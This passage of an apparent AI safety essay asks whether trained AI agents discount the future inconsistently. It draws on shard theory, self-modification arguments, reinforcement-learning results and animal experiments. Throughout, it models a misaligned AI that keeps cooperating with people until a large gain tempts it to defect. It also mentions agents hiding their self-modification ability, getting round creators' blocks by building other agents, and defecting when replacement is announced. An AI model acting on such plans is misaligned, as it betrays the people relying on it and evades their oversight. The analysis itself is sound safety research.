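It is also unclear how closely language models resemble this planner. Some programs search a set number of moves ahead by design, whereas a language model may learn to plan over different distances in different tasks. If it knows when its episode will end, it may be more like a time-consistent agent that counts every reward up to a fixed final step.

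### Drives that a visible reward can trigger

The agents discussed so far all choose by adding up weighted rewards, but according to shard theory, trained agents may not work that way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory to explain human values. In their view, values are influences on decisions, called shards, that people acquire through reinforcement and that become active in certain contexts.

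*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) applies the same idea to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. In its example, a baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth, and the reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly beforehand. If one of them responds to a bright red disk in the centre of his view, he becomes more likely to reach for the next lollipop he sees. Over time, such computations can join into larger shards that influence behaviour in more situations.

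A visible reward might therefore activate a shard that had little influence while the agent was planning. Udell suggests that this is why someone may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Other shards lead the person to avoid reminders of alcohol, which keeps the drinking shard inactive, but when a reminder appears anyway, the drinking shard drives behavior. An observer might see this as a present-biased person failing to keep a commitment.

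However, a present-biased agent responds to how soon it can have a reward, whereas a shard responds to cues. A picture of a drink might activate a person's drinking shard even if they couldn't have a drink until next week, and a bottle within reach might have no effect if they didn't notice it.

Shard theorists claim little about discounting itself. Pope and Turner suggest that near and distant opportunities may activate different shards in people, but they admit they can't satisfactorily explain why. Udell does not derive a discount function from reinforcement, and he thinks the theory as a whole probably won't work out. He also argues that shards which negotiate perfectly would act much like a single utility function. If shards negotiate better in more capable agents, those agents might have fewer reversals of this kind.

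Some critics of the counting argument, including Pope, are sympathetic to this picture. He and Belrose describe AIs as learning many context-dependent heuristics, without a separate inner goal. Someone can therefore reject the counting argument and still doubt that trained agents will be consistent. *ai agents have contextual utility functions* (2026) likewise argues that AI agents probably don't always want the same things.

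Some experimental evidence suggests that a network's goals can depend on context. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers, who included Turner, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Using three measures of distance, they predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activated the network's pursuit of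 it. They also found internal signals that tracked the cheese, and by changing one activation they could often send the network to a different part of the maze.

These results fit shard theory better than they fit discounting, since a discounter's behavior should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks. But they do not show time-inconsistency. The network received the whole maze as input from the start, and the researchers did not identify a plan that it later abandoned. The network was also small, with 3.5 million parameters, and only navigated mazes.

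A cue may not cause a very sudden change, because neural networks tend to learn functions in which small changes in input produce only small changes in output. Belrose and Pope use this tendency to argue against scheming, which would require an AI to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. The objection is weaker here, because a large reward within reach may be an obvious change in the agent's situation.

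### Learning impatience from people

An AI might also acquire present bias from people. Miller and Yampolskiy briefly suggest that an AGI that adopted some combination of human preferences could inherit their inconsistency. Language models seem especially likely to do so, because they first learn by predicting text that people have written. Belrose and Pope argue that training shapes virtually all AIs to mimic some set of data, so a model that successfully imitates data showing the pursuit of a goal will appear to pursue a similar goal. They consider it an open question which of the many patterns in the data will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

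A model could learn either patience or impatience from human text, which contains stories about people who give in to temptation, but also budgets, contracts and advice about saving. It could also learn to write convincingly about both kinds of behaviour without being present-biased when it acts as an agent.

Even if a trained agent copied people's average present bias, the effect would be smaller than in the cooperation model above, where the agent took gains above 60.4. With Cheung and colleagues' β of 0.938 for money, the agent would take only gains above about 94, and with their β of 0.750 for other rewards, only gains above about 75.

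Developers might also pass human impatience on to agents by inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that such methods must either assume a discount rate or estimate one from behaviour. Because people discount hyperbolically, the estimated rate may result from the method rather than from what people value.

Suppose a developer observes the person in the Monday example and assumes that he discounts exponentially. On Monday he plans to wait for the 30, which implies that δ is above 16/30, or about 0.53. On Tuesday he takes the 16, which implies that δ is below 16/30. An AI trained with either estimate would discount exponentially, so it would be time-consistent. But an AI trained using only the Tuesday data would learn to be very impatient, and it would plan from the start to take gains that the person had hoped to refuse.

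## The case that capable agents will keep to their plans

Even if training gave an agent time-inconsistent preferences, the agent might not keep them. An agent that foresees its own reversals has a reason to prevent them, and if it can rewrite its preferences, it might remove the inconsistency permanently. Ordinary training may also make agents consistent from the start.

### Removing the conflict by self-modification

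Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 talk, that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave like the rational agent of economic theory. He expected such a system to examine itself and remove its irrationalities, as long as this did not require too many resources, because it would benefit from improvements to its software forever after. He added that irrationality in a whole system often results from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The agent in the Monday example fits that description, since its Monday and Tuesday preferences are each coherent but conflict.

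Omohundro also expected AIs to protect their goals from change, because an agent whose goals changed would stop pursuing its current ones. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that might make itself value retribution if this would deter others from harming it. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception to time-inconsistent agents. Such an agent's future selves are in a sense other agents, so it may be willing to change its preferences to improve its future selves' behavior.

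Their repair replaces the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the agent adopted the new weight. Suppose the agent adopts it on Monday. The 16 on Tuesday is then worth 8 and the 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, as before. On Tuesday, m is 1. The 16 has a weight of 1/(1 + 0 + 1) and is still worth 8, and the 30 has a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 1) and is still worth 10, so the agent waits for the 30.

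The repair works because it attaches weights to dates instead of delays. A commenter suggests the same approach in *Any temporal discounting other than temporal is provably inconsistent*.

If the agent waited until Tuesday to make the repair, m would be 0 that day, and the agent would still prefer the 16. Similarly, if the present-biased agent in the cooperation model fixed its weights this week, it would still take any gain above 60.4 this week, but only gains above 100 from next week on.

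A repaired hyperbolic agent would also grow more patient. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) pointed out that its discounting would flatten over the rest of its life. On the day of the repair, it would give tomorrow half as much weight as today, but 99 days later it would give tomorrow only 1 percent less weight than today. A misaligned agent that had repaired itself would therefore find it easier to keep cooperating, but also easier to wait for a better chance to defect.

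An agent could instead become consistent by accepting its future impatience, as abramdemski also suggests, so consistency alone does not make an agent patient. Miller and Yampolskiy's reasoning suggests that an agent would not choose this route, because if it preferred its future preferences, it would already have them. But outside pressures, such as further training, might push it in that direction.

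### Why an agent might not make the repair

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not change its preferences, at least at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its creators have blocked such changes. This is a serious obstacle for current language models, which normally cannot edit their own parameters during use and have no explicit discount formula to edit. Omohundro thought that a powerful system would treat any such barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building other agents to do what it could not. The obstacle may therefore matter less as systems become more capable.

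An agent might also not want to make the change because it could conflict with other goals. Salib (2024) gives a broader reason for reluctance in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that an AI that creates a more capable successor faces the same alignment problem that people face with AI. Suppose an AI's objective counts only the paper clips it makes itself. If it copies this objective into a more capable system, that system will count only its own paper clips and may eliminate the original as a competitor. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise this danger before they can solve it, and so to put off improving themselves.

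Salib's argument is about increases in capability, but the repair changes only how an agent discounts. Doing nothing also leaves a time-inconsistent agent in conflict with its future self. But a failed repair could be worse than that conflict. In the earlier example of an agent that foresees taking a gain of 80, commitment would raise the value of cooperating from 50.4 to 60.4. If the agent would lose every future benefit when the repair failed, it should attempt the repair only if the chance of failure is below about 17 percent.

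An agent that can bind its future self by other means does not need the repair. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its future self's intelligence or information, so that the future self follows the old plan rather than risk a worse decision. Where this works, the agent still keeps to its plan, so it is hardly a reason to doubt consistency. They note that it fails if the future self may face too many situations for the past self to specify what to do in each.

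Commitment can also fail in other ways. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) considers an agent that can pay at the outset to add rewards to later steps of a task. In some cases, the agent still earns exponentially less than the maximum possible. Deleting options, as a deadline does, is more powerful. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) gives other examples of commitment, such as leaving money in escrow or making a public promise, but notes that an agent cannot commit a future copy that will not remember the commitment. An AI that does not remember earlier episodes would need some external arrangement that works without its memory.

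Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AI planning to turn against people might delay repairing its discounting to hide its ability to modify itself. But the plan requires patience, and an unrepaired agent might abandon it for an immediate gain. The longer the agent needs to wait, the more it has to lose by delaying the repair.

Their fifth reason is that the repair would take time. An AI in the middle of a rapid increase in intelligence might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on it, because the expansion of the universe would meanwhile put some resources permanently out of its reach. This would explain only a short delay in making the repair. A present-biased agent might also procrastinate over the repair, as it would over any project that requires effort up front. A fully naive agent would see no need for it.

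Finally, a repaired agent must know how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate proved that in some tasks, an agent cannot keep to its original plan by looking only at its current situation, because the right action depends on when it got there. An AI without a reliable record of time might therefore be unable to apply the new weights. A more remote concern is that relativity could leave the agent without a single measure of elapsed time if it expected to travel near a black hole or close to the speed of light.

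The self-correction argument is therefore most convincing for agents that foresee their reversals, can edit themselves safely and can keep track of time. It is much weaker for naive agents, which are the most likely to hold back for a long time and then suddenly defect.

### What training rewards

If training had already made agents time-consistent, they would not need to correct themselves. Standard reinforcement learning either discounts exponentially or sums rewards until a fixed episode ends, and both objectives are time-consistent.

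An agent that keeps to its plan can still appear to change its mind if it has a fixed end date. Suppose an episode lasts 100 weeks, cooperation is worth 1 a week, and the agent values every week until the end equally. In week 40 it would refuse to defect for a gain of 50, because it would lose 61 weeks of cooperation, including the current one. In week 60 it would defect for the same gain, because only 41 weeks remain. In Halevy's terms, the agent violates time invariance but not time consistency, since it had planned both choices from the start.

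By contrast, an agent that always looked 100 weeks ahead would reverse its plans, like the ten-week planner described earlier. An AI that cares only about reward within its episode therefore need not reverse its preferences if it knows when the episode ends. It may still defect as the end approaches.

Rewarding whole episodes also favours agents that carry out their plans. An agent that plans to wait for the 30 but takes the 16 scores only 16, so training shifts it towards waiting. This would be true even if developers used hyperbolic weights, as long as they measured all delays from the start of the episode. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, an agent trained this way would learn to join and exercise, because that plan scores highest from the start. Reversals arise when an agent instead measures delays from its current step.

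Whole-episode rewards have limits. An agent that always takes the 16 during training may never discover the 30. Training also gives no direct reward for handling trade-offs beyond the episode, so success at hour-long tasks may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months. And if grabbing a gain raises the episode's score, training will reinforce it.

Rare temptations also provide only a weak training signal. In the cooperation model, the present-biased agent loses an average of only 0.46 per opportunity through its reversals, judged by its original plan, compared with a relationship worth 100. Such a small loss might go unnoticed in training among all the other things that affect an agent's score.

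Developers can also introduce time inconsistency by changing an agent's objective. Lesmana and Pun (2021) warn in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* that any change to a time-consistent objective may make it inconsistent. They note that designers often make such changes for practical reasons, such as making an agent more adaptable.

Changing an agent's discount factor between steps has the same effect, as it did for the earlier agent whose δ fell between Monday and Tuesday. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* describes a milder case, where the factor falls from 0.95 to 0.75 after one step.

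A designer may also deliberately combine a patient objective with an impatient one, as in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018). This can make the agent inconsistent in the same way as the agent in Pitis's example of work and play.

### Weights that are nearly consistent

Training might make an agent almost consistent without making it perfectly so. Lattimore and Hutter proved a continuity theorem that limits how much such an agent can lose. They define its regret as the value of its best initial plan minus the value of what it actually does, both judged by its initial weights. If no reward exceeds 1, the regret is at most

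ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t).

D(j, k) is the total difference between the agent's weights at steps j and k, counting only dates from the later step onwards. For any small ε the agent chooses, t is the step by which the expected value remaining under the best plan is at most ε.

We can apply this to beta-delta weights. Rescaling an agent's weights at any step doesn't change its choices, so we can rescale them until they differ only because of β. With δ = 0.99, the bound on regret approaches 99 × (1 − β). For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 99β.

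| β | Limit on regret | Value of 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.938 (people's average for money) | 6.1 | 93.9 |
| 0.6 | 39.6 | 60.4 |

The theorem is reassuring when β is close to 1. In the cooperation model, an agent with β = 0.99 plans to defect only for gains above 100 but would actually defect for gains above 99. Only about 0.009 percent of opportunities lie between those thresholds, while 0.13 percent exceed 100, so the agent is far more likely to defect as planned than because of a reversal. With β = 0.6, the limit is too loose to be very reassuring. Regret also measures only the agent's own loss, so a defection that causes almost no regret could still do people great harm.

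Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead but otherwise use consistent weights. The cut-off makes little difference if such an agent looks far enough ahead. With δ = 0.99, an agent that looks 500 steps ahead ignores 0.7 percent of the total weight.

In the example showing that the limit is nearly tight, the agent gives no weight to the current step's reward and a weight of, say, 0.01 to each later reward. At every step, it prefers to wait for a slightly better reward at the next step. Over about 100 steps, its initial plan is worth almost 1, but it ends up with about 0.01. The weights it uses at successive steps differ by only 0.01 in total, but that is as large as any single weight, so the agent is not really close to consistent.

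The theorem applies to naive agents, which do whatever looks best at each step without foreseeing their reversals. It does not cover sophisticated agents, and Rabin and O'Donoghue showed that these can lose a great deal from even a slight bias.

### Agreement between successive selves

A sophisticated agent can settle on a stable policy without changing its preferences. In the game between successive selves described earlier, each player chooses the action for only one step but judges the resulting rewards by its own weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, whatever has happened so far, no player could do better by changing only its own action. An agent that adopts such a policy never has a reason to abandon it, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one exists under their assumptions.

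In one example, the first player weights the rewards at three successive steps by 2, 1 and 2. The second player weights the rewards at the second and third steps by 3 and 1. The first player can stop and collect 4 immediately, or collect 1 and leave the next choice to the second player.

| Path | Rewards | Value to first player | Value to second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not reached |
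| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player most wants the agent to continue and then wait. But it knows that the second player would take the 3, so it stops and takes the 4. The policy is stable, but under it the agent takes an immediate gain because it cannot trust its later self. If the 4 came from betraying people, the agent would betray them at the first opportunity and never regret having departed from its plan. For the same reason, the sophisticated agent in the cooperation model defected much sooner than the naive one.

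Training could produce policies of this kind. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives a procedure that turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one over repeated rounds. For a problem with T periods, this takes at most T − 1 rounds, because each round brings the agent's strategy at least one step closer to the sophisticated one. In the earlier film example, an agent trained this way would see the worst film instead of the second best.

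Lesmana and Pun developed a more general learning method for problems with a fixed end. It works backwards from the final step, and they proved that it finds an equilibrium policy. They argue that such a policy can be better than sticking to an initial plan, since circumstances may change in ways the agent didn't expect.

To compute a stable policy, the agent must know exactly how its discount weights will change. There may also be more than one stable policy, which Lattimore and Hutter regard as another reason for designers to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

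### Trading in circles

Omohundro argues for rationality partly by pointing to the losses that irrational agents suffer. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between the three cities, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Other agents can also profit from such preferences by offering trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

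A trader can exploit a time-inconsistent agent's changes of preference even if the agent has no circular preferences on any given day. Suppose the agent in the Monday example owns a ticket that pays 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it values this ticket at 8 and a ticket that pays 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it will pay 1 to swap the first for the second. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it will pay 0.5 to swap back. It ends up with its original ticket, having paid the trader 1.5. An agent with consistent preferences would not pay for both swaps unless it had learned something new.

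This trade works only if the agent is naive. A sophisticated agent would foresee on Monday that it would reverse the exchange on Tuesday, so it would refuse to pay the 1. It might still pay for an exchange that it could not reverse, but then it would be getting commitment in return.

The argument shows that inconsistency can make an agent lose resources, but not that trained agents will be consistent. To exploit an inconsistent agent, someone must know its preferences, offer the right trades and have a reason to do so. Omohundro himself notes that economic competition and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit. He expects a self-improving AI to consider every possible vulnerability, but only if fixing them takes few enough resources. People remain present-biased on average, even though they live among traders who could profit from that bias.

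*AI prediction case study 5* draws a similar distinction about Omohundro's work. It finds strong evidence that an AI could develop the drives he describes, but holds that further assumptions are needed to show that AIs generally would. Reinforcement learning might train agents to keep to their plans if they repeatedly lost reward by reversing them, but ordinary training tasks may contain few such cases.

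Exploitation might change an agent's behaviour without removing its present bias. After losing 1.5 a few times, a naive agent might learn to refuse the Monday exchange. The trader could no longer profit from it, but on Tuesday the agent would still prefer 16 immediately to 30 the next day.

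## The case that apparent impatience is uncertainty or error

An agent that takes a reward of 16 today over 30 tomorrow does not necessarily care less about tomorrow. It may doubt that the 30 will arrive, misjudge what it is worth, or have a better use for the day it would spend waiting. In each case, better information could change the agent's choice without changing its preferences. Whether such an agent would abandon a plan to cooperate depends on how its beliefs change as time passes.

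### An unknown risk of losing the reward

Suppose an agent cares equally about rewards at all times, but a reward might never arrive, for example because the other party breaks a promise or someone shuts the agent down. If the hazard rate is a constant λ per day, the chance that a reward is still available after t days is e^(−λt). An agent that knows λ should weight the reward by that chance, which is exponential discounting with a daily discount factor of δ = e^(−λ).

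In 1998, Peter Sozou worked out what the agent should do if it does not know λ. Fedus and colleagues set out his derivation. The agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible hazard rates. Suppose the prior is exponential with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. The weight on a reward t days away is then the average of e^(−λt) over the prior:

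∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt), integrating over λ from 0 to infinity.

This is hyperbolic discounting, and with k = 1 it is the discount function in the Monday example. Other priors give other curves, but any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the weights fall proportionally faster at first than later. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains that a deal that still holds after 80 months is probably safe, so it will probably still hold after 100.

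There is some evidence that people's apparent impatience reflects doubt that delayed rewards will arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that the probability people assigned to receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with delay. People whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply, although this correlation does not show that doubt caused the discounting.

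### Updating on survival

If an agent's rewards have survived until Tuesday, the agent should think a high hazard rate λ is less likely than before, because a high rate would probably have destroyed them already. By Bayes' rule, its distribution over λ is still exponential after s days, but the mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks). An agent that ignores this evidence and returns to its prior at every decision behaves differently.

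| Agent (k = 1) | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, on Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Updating agent, on Tuesday | 16 | 20 | Wait |
| Agent that returns to its prior, on Tuesday | 16 | 15 | Take the 16 |

Both of the updating agent's values have doubled, so its ranking is unchanged. In general, surviving multiplies all its remaining weights by the same number. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. When k = 1, its weights are proportional to the repaired weights 1/(1 + t + m) that Miller and Yampolskiy proposed.

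*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proved more generally that an agent that updates on its survival is time-consistent exactly when its preferences, leaving the risk aside, are exponential. This holds however the hazard rate varies over time. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin) likewise points out that Sozou's model cannot explain why people abandon their plans. An unknown risk therefore explains steep short-run discounting, but explains preference reversals only if the agent fails to update on its survival.

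Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, simulated agents that update their estimates of risk. In one task, the agent spent its income at first and began to invest once it had survived long enough to estimate that the risk was low. They call this a preference reversal, but the agent became more patient, and it could have predicted the change from the start.

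Applying this to the cooperation model requires a different prior. Under Sozou's prior, the weights fall so slowly that endless cooperation has infinite value, so the agent would never defect. A prior that makes very low hazard rates less likely can give weights of 1/(1 + t/50)² and an average hazard rate of 4 percent a week. If cooperation provides a steady flow of 1 a week, it is then worth 50 at the start and 50 + s to an updating agent after s weeks. After a year, such an agent would refuse any gain below 102.

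An agent that returns to its prior would defect for any gain above 50, however long cooperation had lasted. But 20 weeks before the opportunity, it would plan to refuse any gain below 70. If the gain were 60, its preference would flip with ten weeks left, so someone who checked every week would have some warning, whereas there was none in the beta-delta model.

A language model without memory between episodes might resemble this second agent, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. If the model cannot tell how long an arrangement has lasted, it must use the same weights in every episode. Unless it is certain of the hazard rate, those weights are not exponential, so it can reverse its plans. More intelligence would not help without evidence of how much time had passed, but a dated record of the arrangement might be enough if the model drew the right conclusion from it.

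Even an agent that updates perfectly could defect suddenly if it learned that the risk had risen. With a known risk of 1 percent a week and no other discounting, cooperation is worth 100. If the risk rises to 2 percent, perhaps because the developer announces a replacement, cooperation is worth 50, and the agent would defect for a gain of 80 that it had planned to refuse. The agent changes its plan because it has learned something new, so this is not time inconsistency. Better memory would not prevent the defection, and a more capable agent might notice the change in risk sooner.

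### Reinforcement learners with hyperbolic weights

Fedus and colleagues designed their hyperbolic agent, which combines values learned for many discount factors, to cope with unknown risks of this kind. They first tested it in an environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. At each step the agent may die, with a probability set by a hidden hazard rate that averages 0.05 and changes between episodes. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents using a single discount factor. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, and the best single discount factor's was 0.266. The agent made only one choice per episode, so it could not reverse a plan.

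The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari video games. But another agent that learned over many horizons but acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning over many horizons, not from acting on hyperbolic discounting. This is unsurprising, since Atari games contain little of the unknown risk that would favour hyperbolic weights.

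The hyperbolic agent does not update on its survival. *Decoupling Time and Risk* describes the agent's objective as one that "resets at every time step", which makes the agent like the one that returns to its prior. The time-consistent version of the objective multiplies the weight on each discount factor by that factor at every step. This shifts weight from high hazard rates to low ones, as Bayesian updating does. Pitis's agent stays consistent in the same way.

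The consistent replacement outperformed the inconsistent agent in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. It kept a considerable advantage even when the inconsistent agent also received the time as an input. Developers who choose hyperbolic discounting would therefore have a practical reason to make their agents consistent.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent that combines several discount factors and learns which to rely on in each situation. It adjusts the mixture to predict total undiscounted reward, so the aim is to earn more over the whole task, not to imitate human impatience. The agent adapted well to three successive grid-world tasks, although in the last one about half of the training runs favoured poor discount factors.

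### Uncertainty about when the reward will arrive

Dasgupta and Maskin instead attribute reversals to the agent's uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush while it waits for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit first.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 16 and are due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 20 and are due on day 10. Either could ripen early, with a probability of 8 percent for each day before the due date. The crows arrive at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the raspberries have an expected value of 10.9 and the blackberries 11.6, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If neither has ripened after four days, the raspberries have an expected value of 14.6 and the blackberries 13.8, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

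The blackberries were attractive only because they might ripen early, and that has become less likely. The bird has learned something new, so it is not time-inconsistent. It benefits from switching and would not want to commit in advance.

Real inconsistency can arise if the animal cannot observe these probabilities and instead follows an urge that evolved to suit typical cases. In experiments with pigeons, the timing of the food was fixed, so waiting could not reveal anything. Many birds that first chose the larger, later reward still switched to the smaller one. With repeated experience, many of these birds learned to peck a key that removed the option of switching.

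Training could give an AI a similar habit. If late rewards in training often arrived early or not at all, the agent might learn to give up on them as the smaller reward drew near. It might then do the same when rewards follow a fixed schedule, and break off cooperation it had planned to continue. Greater capability should help if it lets the agent recognise the new schedule. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if animals could observe the probabilities, evolution should have led them to choose correctly.

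### Noisy forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how an agent that is perfectly patient can appear impatient because it forecasts distant rewards less accurately. The agent imagines a reward worth u and obtains an estimate equal to u plus random noise. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent knows that its estimate is noisy, so it moves the estimate towards μ, the average value of rewards of that kind. On average, it ends up with

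μ + D(t) × (u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

Here α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the rewards. If μ = 0, the agent behaves on average as if it discounted hyperbolically. With α = 1, it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10 on Monday, but values them at 16 and 15 on Tuesday.

The agent takes the 16 on Tuesday because it can now estimate that reward precisely, while its estimate of the 30 is still noisy. It has no self-control problem and does not want to commit itself. Gabaix and Laibson's model also predicts that agents will appear less impatient if they are more intelligent, have more relevant experience or think for longer. If the noise had half the standard deviation, α would be 0.25, so the agent would value the 30 at 24 on Tuesday and wait.

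Memory matters less here than it does when the hazard rate is unknown. In the basic model, the latest forecast already contains all the useful information in the earlier ones, so remembering them would not help.

The result also depends on what the agent expects. If μ = 20, the agent values the 16 at 18 and the 30 at 23.3 on Monday, then at 16 and 25 on Tuesday. It prefers the 30 on both days, so it waits. The noise makes the agent underestimate rewards that are better than usual and overestimate those that are worse. An agent that has received steady benefits from cooperation for years should expect them to continue, so it need not undervalue them.

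The agent could still underestimate a future temptation. Suppose it correctly values continued cooperation at 60, and in three weeks it will be able to gain 80 by defecting. If μ = 0 and α = 1 for such gains, it expects to gain about 20 and plans to keep cooperating. When the opportunity arrives, it sees the full 80 and defects.

In this case, better forecasting would not prevent the defection, because the agent would see from the start that 80 exceeds 60 and plan to defect. Greater capability would keep the agent cooperative only if its mistake had been to underestimate what it would lose by defecting. An agent that had never lost people's cooperation might easily make that mistake.

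Gabaix and Laibson expect impatience caused by noisy forecasts to exist alongside real present bias. Noisy forecasts could also contribute to the inconsistent answers that language models give about delayed payments.

### Monkeys that are patient when they forage

Gabaix and Laibson cite monkeys as evidence that apparent impatience can come from misunderstanding. The monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract task but hardly at all when foraging. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), the source of the experiment, reports steeper discounting in the abstract task. Its fitted hyperbolic curves have k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, which implies that a reward loses 28 to 43 percent of its value in the first second.

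Four rhesus monkeys did both tasks on a computer in the same sessions. In the abstract task, they chose between a smaller, sooner drink and a larger, later one. Each trial lasted six seconds whichever they chose, because a sooner drink was followed by a longer pause. The monkeys could therefore have drunk more by always choosing the larger drink.

In the foraging task, monkeys could stay at a patch and receive a drink after 0.6 seconds, with each drink smaller than the last, or wait up to 12.8 seconds without a drink and start again at a full patch. Impatience should make a monkey stay too long. The monkeys left at close to the time that maximised their reward, and far earlier than their choices in the abstract task predicted. On a given day, a monkey's impatience in one task did not predict its impatience in the other.

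One explanation is that the monkeys ignored the pause after the drink. Suppose a monkey can have 75 microlitres after one second or 135 after five, with a one-second gap between trials and a pause after the drink that brings either option to seven seconds in total. The larger drink then gives more per second. If the monkey leaves out the pause, the options appear to take two seconds and six, and the smaller drink seems to give more per second (37.5 microlitres against 22.5). *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes an earlier experiment in which monkeys chose as if they were maximising reward per second but underestimating the pauses. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* suggests that animals may be unable to learn how long such pauses are.

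Rats fit this explanation less well. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, found that rats stayed too long at foraging patches. When the experimenters moved three seconds of delay from after the reward to before it, the rats left about two harvests earlier, although the total time was the same. The rats also responded to longer pauses after the reward, so they were not simply ignoring these pauses. A model with separate short-run and long-run discounting best fitted their behaviour in both tasks.

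Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have failed to link the two tasks because they tested only simple discount functions. The monkey experiment is thus good evidence that impatience measured in one task may not carry over to another, but it does not show that animals have no present bias.

### Maximising reward per unit of time

An agent may also choose a sooner reward because it can then move on to something else. In the eLife paper *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues analyse agents that maximise their reward per unit of time. They conclude that several supposed signs of irrational discounting are consistent with this aim.

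Suppose an opportunity takes time t and pays r. Between opportunities, the agent spends time T on other things and earns R. If it accepts, it earns (r + R)/(t + T) per unit of time. An immediate reward of v would give it (v + R)/T. Setting these equal gives the immediate reward that is as good as the opportunity:

v = (r − tR/T) / (1 + t/T).

The numerator subtracts what the agent could have earned elsewhere during the delay. The denominator gives hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T. If R = 0 and T is one day, v = r/(1 + t), as in the Monday example.

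The formula also explains why people seem to discount large rewards less than small ones. If T is 10 days and the agent earns 1 a day elsewhere, a five-day delay reduces the value of a reward of 10 by two thirds, to 3.3, but reduces the value of a reward of 100 by just over one third, to 63.3.

However, an agent that maximises its reward rate does not have to abandon its plans. Suppose the Monday problem repeats, with a day's break after each round. Taking the 16 earns 8 a day, because each round lasts two days including the break. Waiting for the 30 earns 10 a day over three days. On Tuesday, the agent should subtract 10 from the 30 for the extra day's wait, which leaves 20. That is still more than 16, so it waits. It would take the 16 only if it ignored Monday and treated Tuesday's choice as a new problem that repeats by itself, because the rates would then be 16 a day for taking the 16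 and 15 a day for waiting.

Such an agent also would not defect in the cooperation model if people never cooperated with it again. A single gain of any size adds nothing to an average over an unlimited future, while losing cooperation permanently lowers that average. If the agent could find new partners after 30 weeks without any benefits, a gain above 30 would be worth taking, but the agent could plan from the start to take it.

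Sutlief and colleagues attribute the remaining errors of people and animals mainly to underweighting time spent outside the current pursuit. An AI that remembers only its current episode might make the same error, because it has no direct experience of the time between tasks. Better records of that time could correct the error. But an AI that ignored that time completely would be impatient from the start. On Monday it would already prefer 16 after one day to 30 after two, since 30 over two days is only 15 a day.

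## What language models choose between money now and money later

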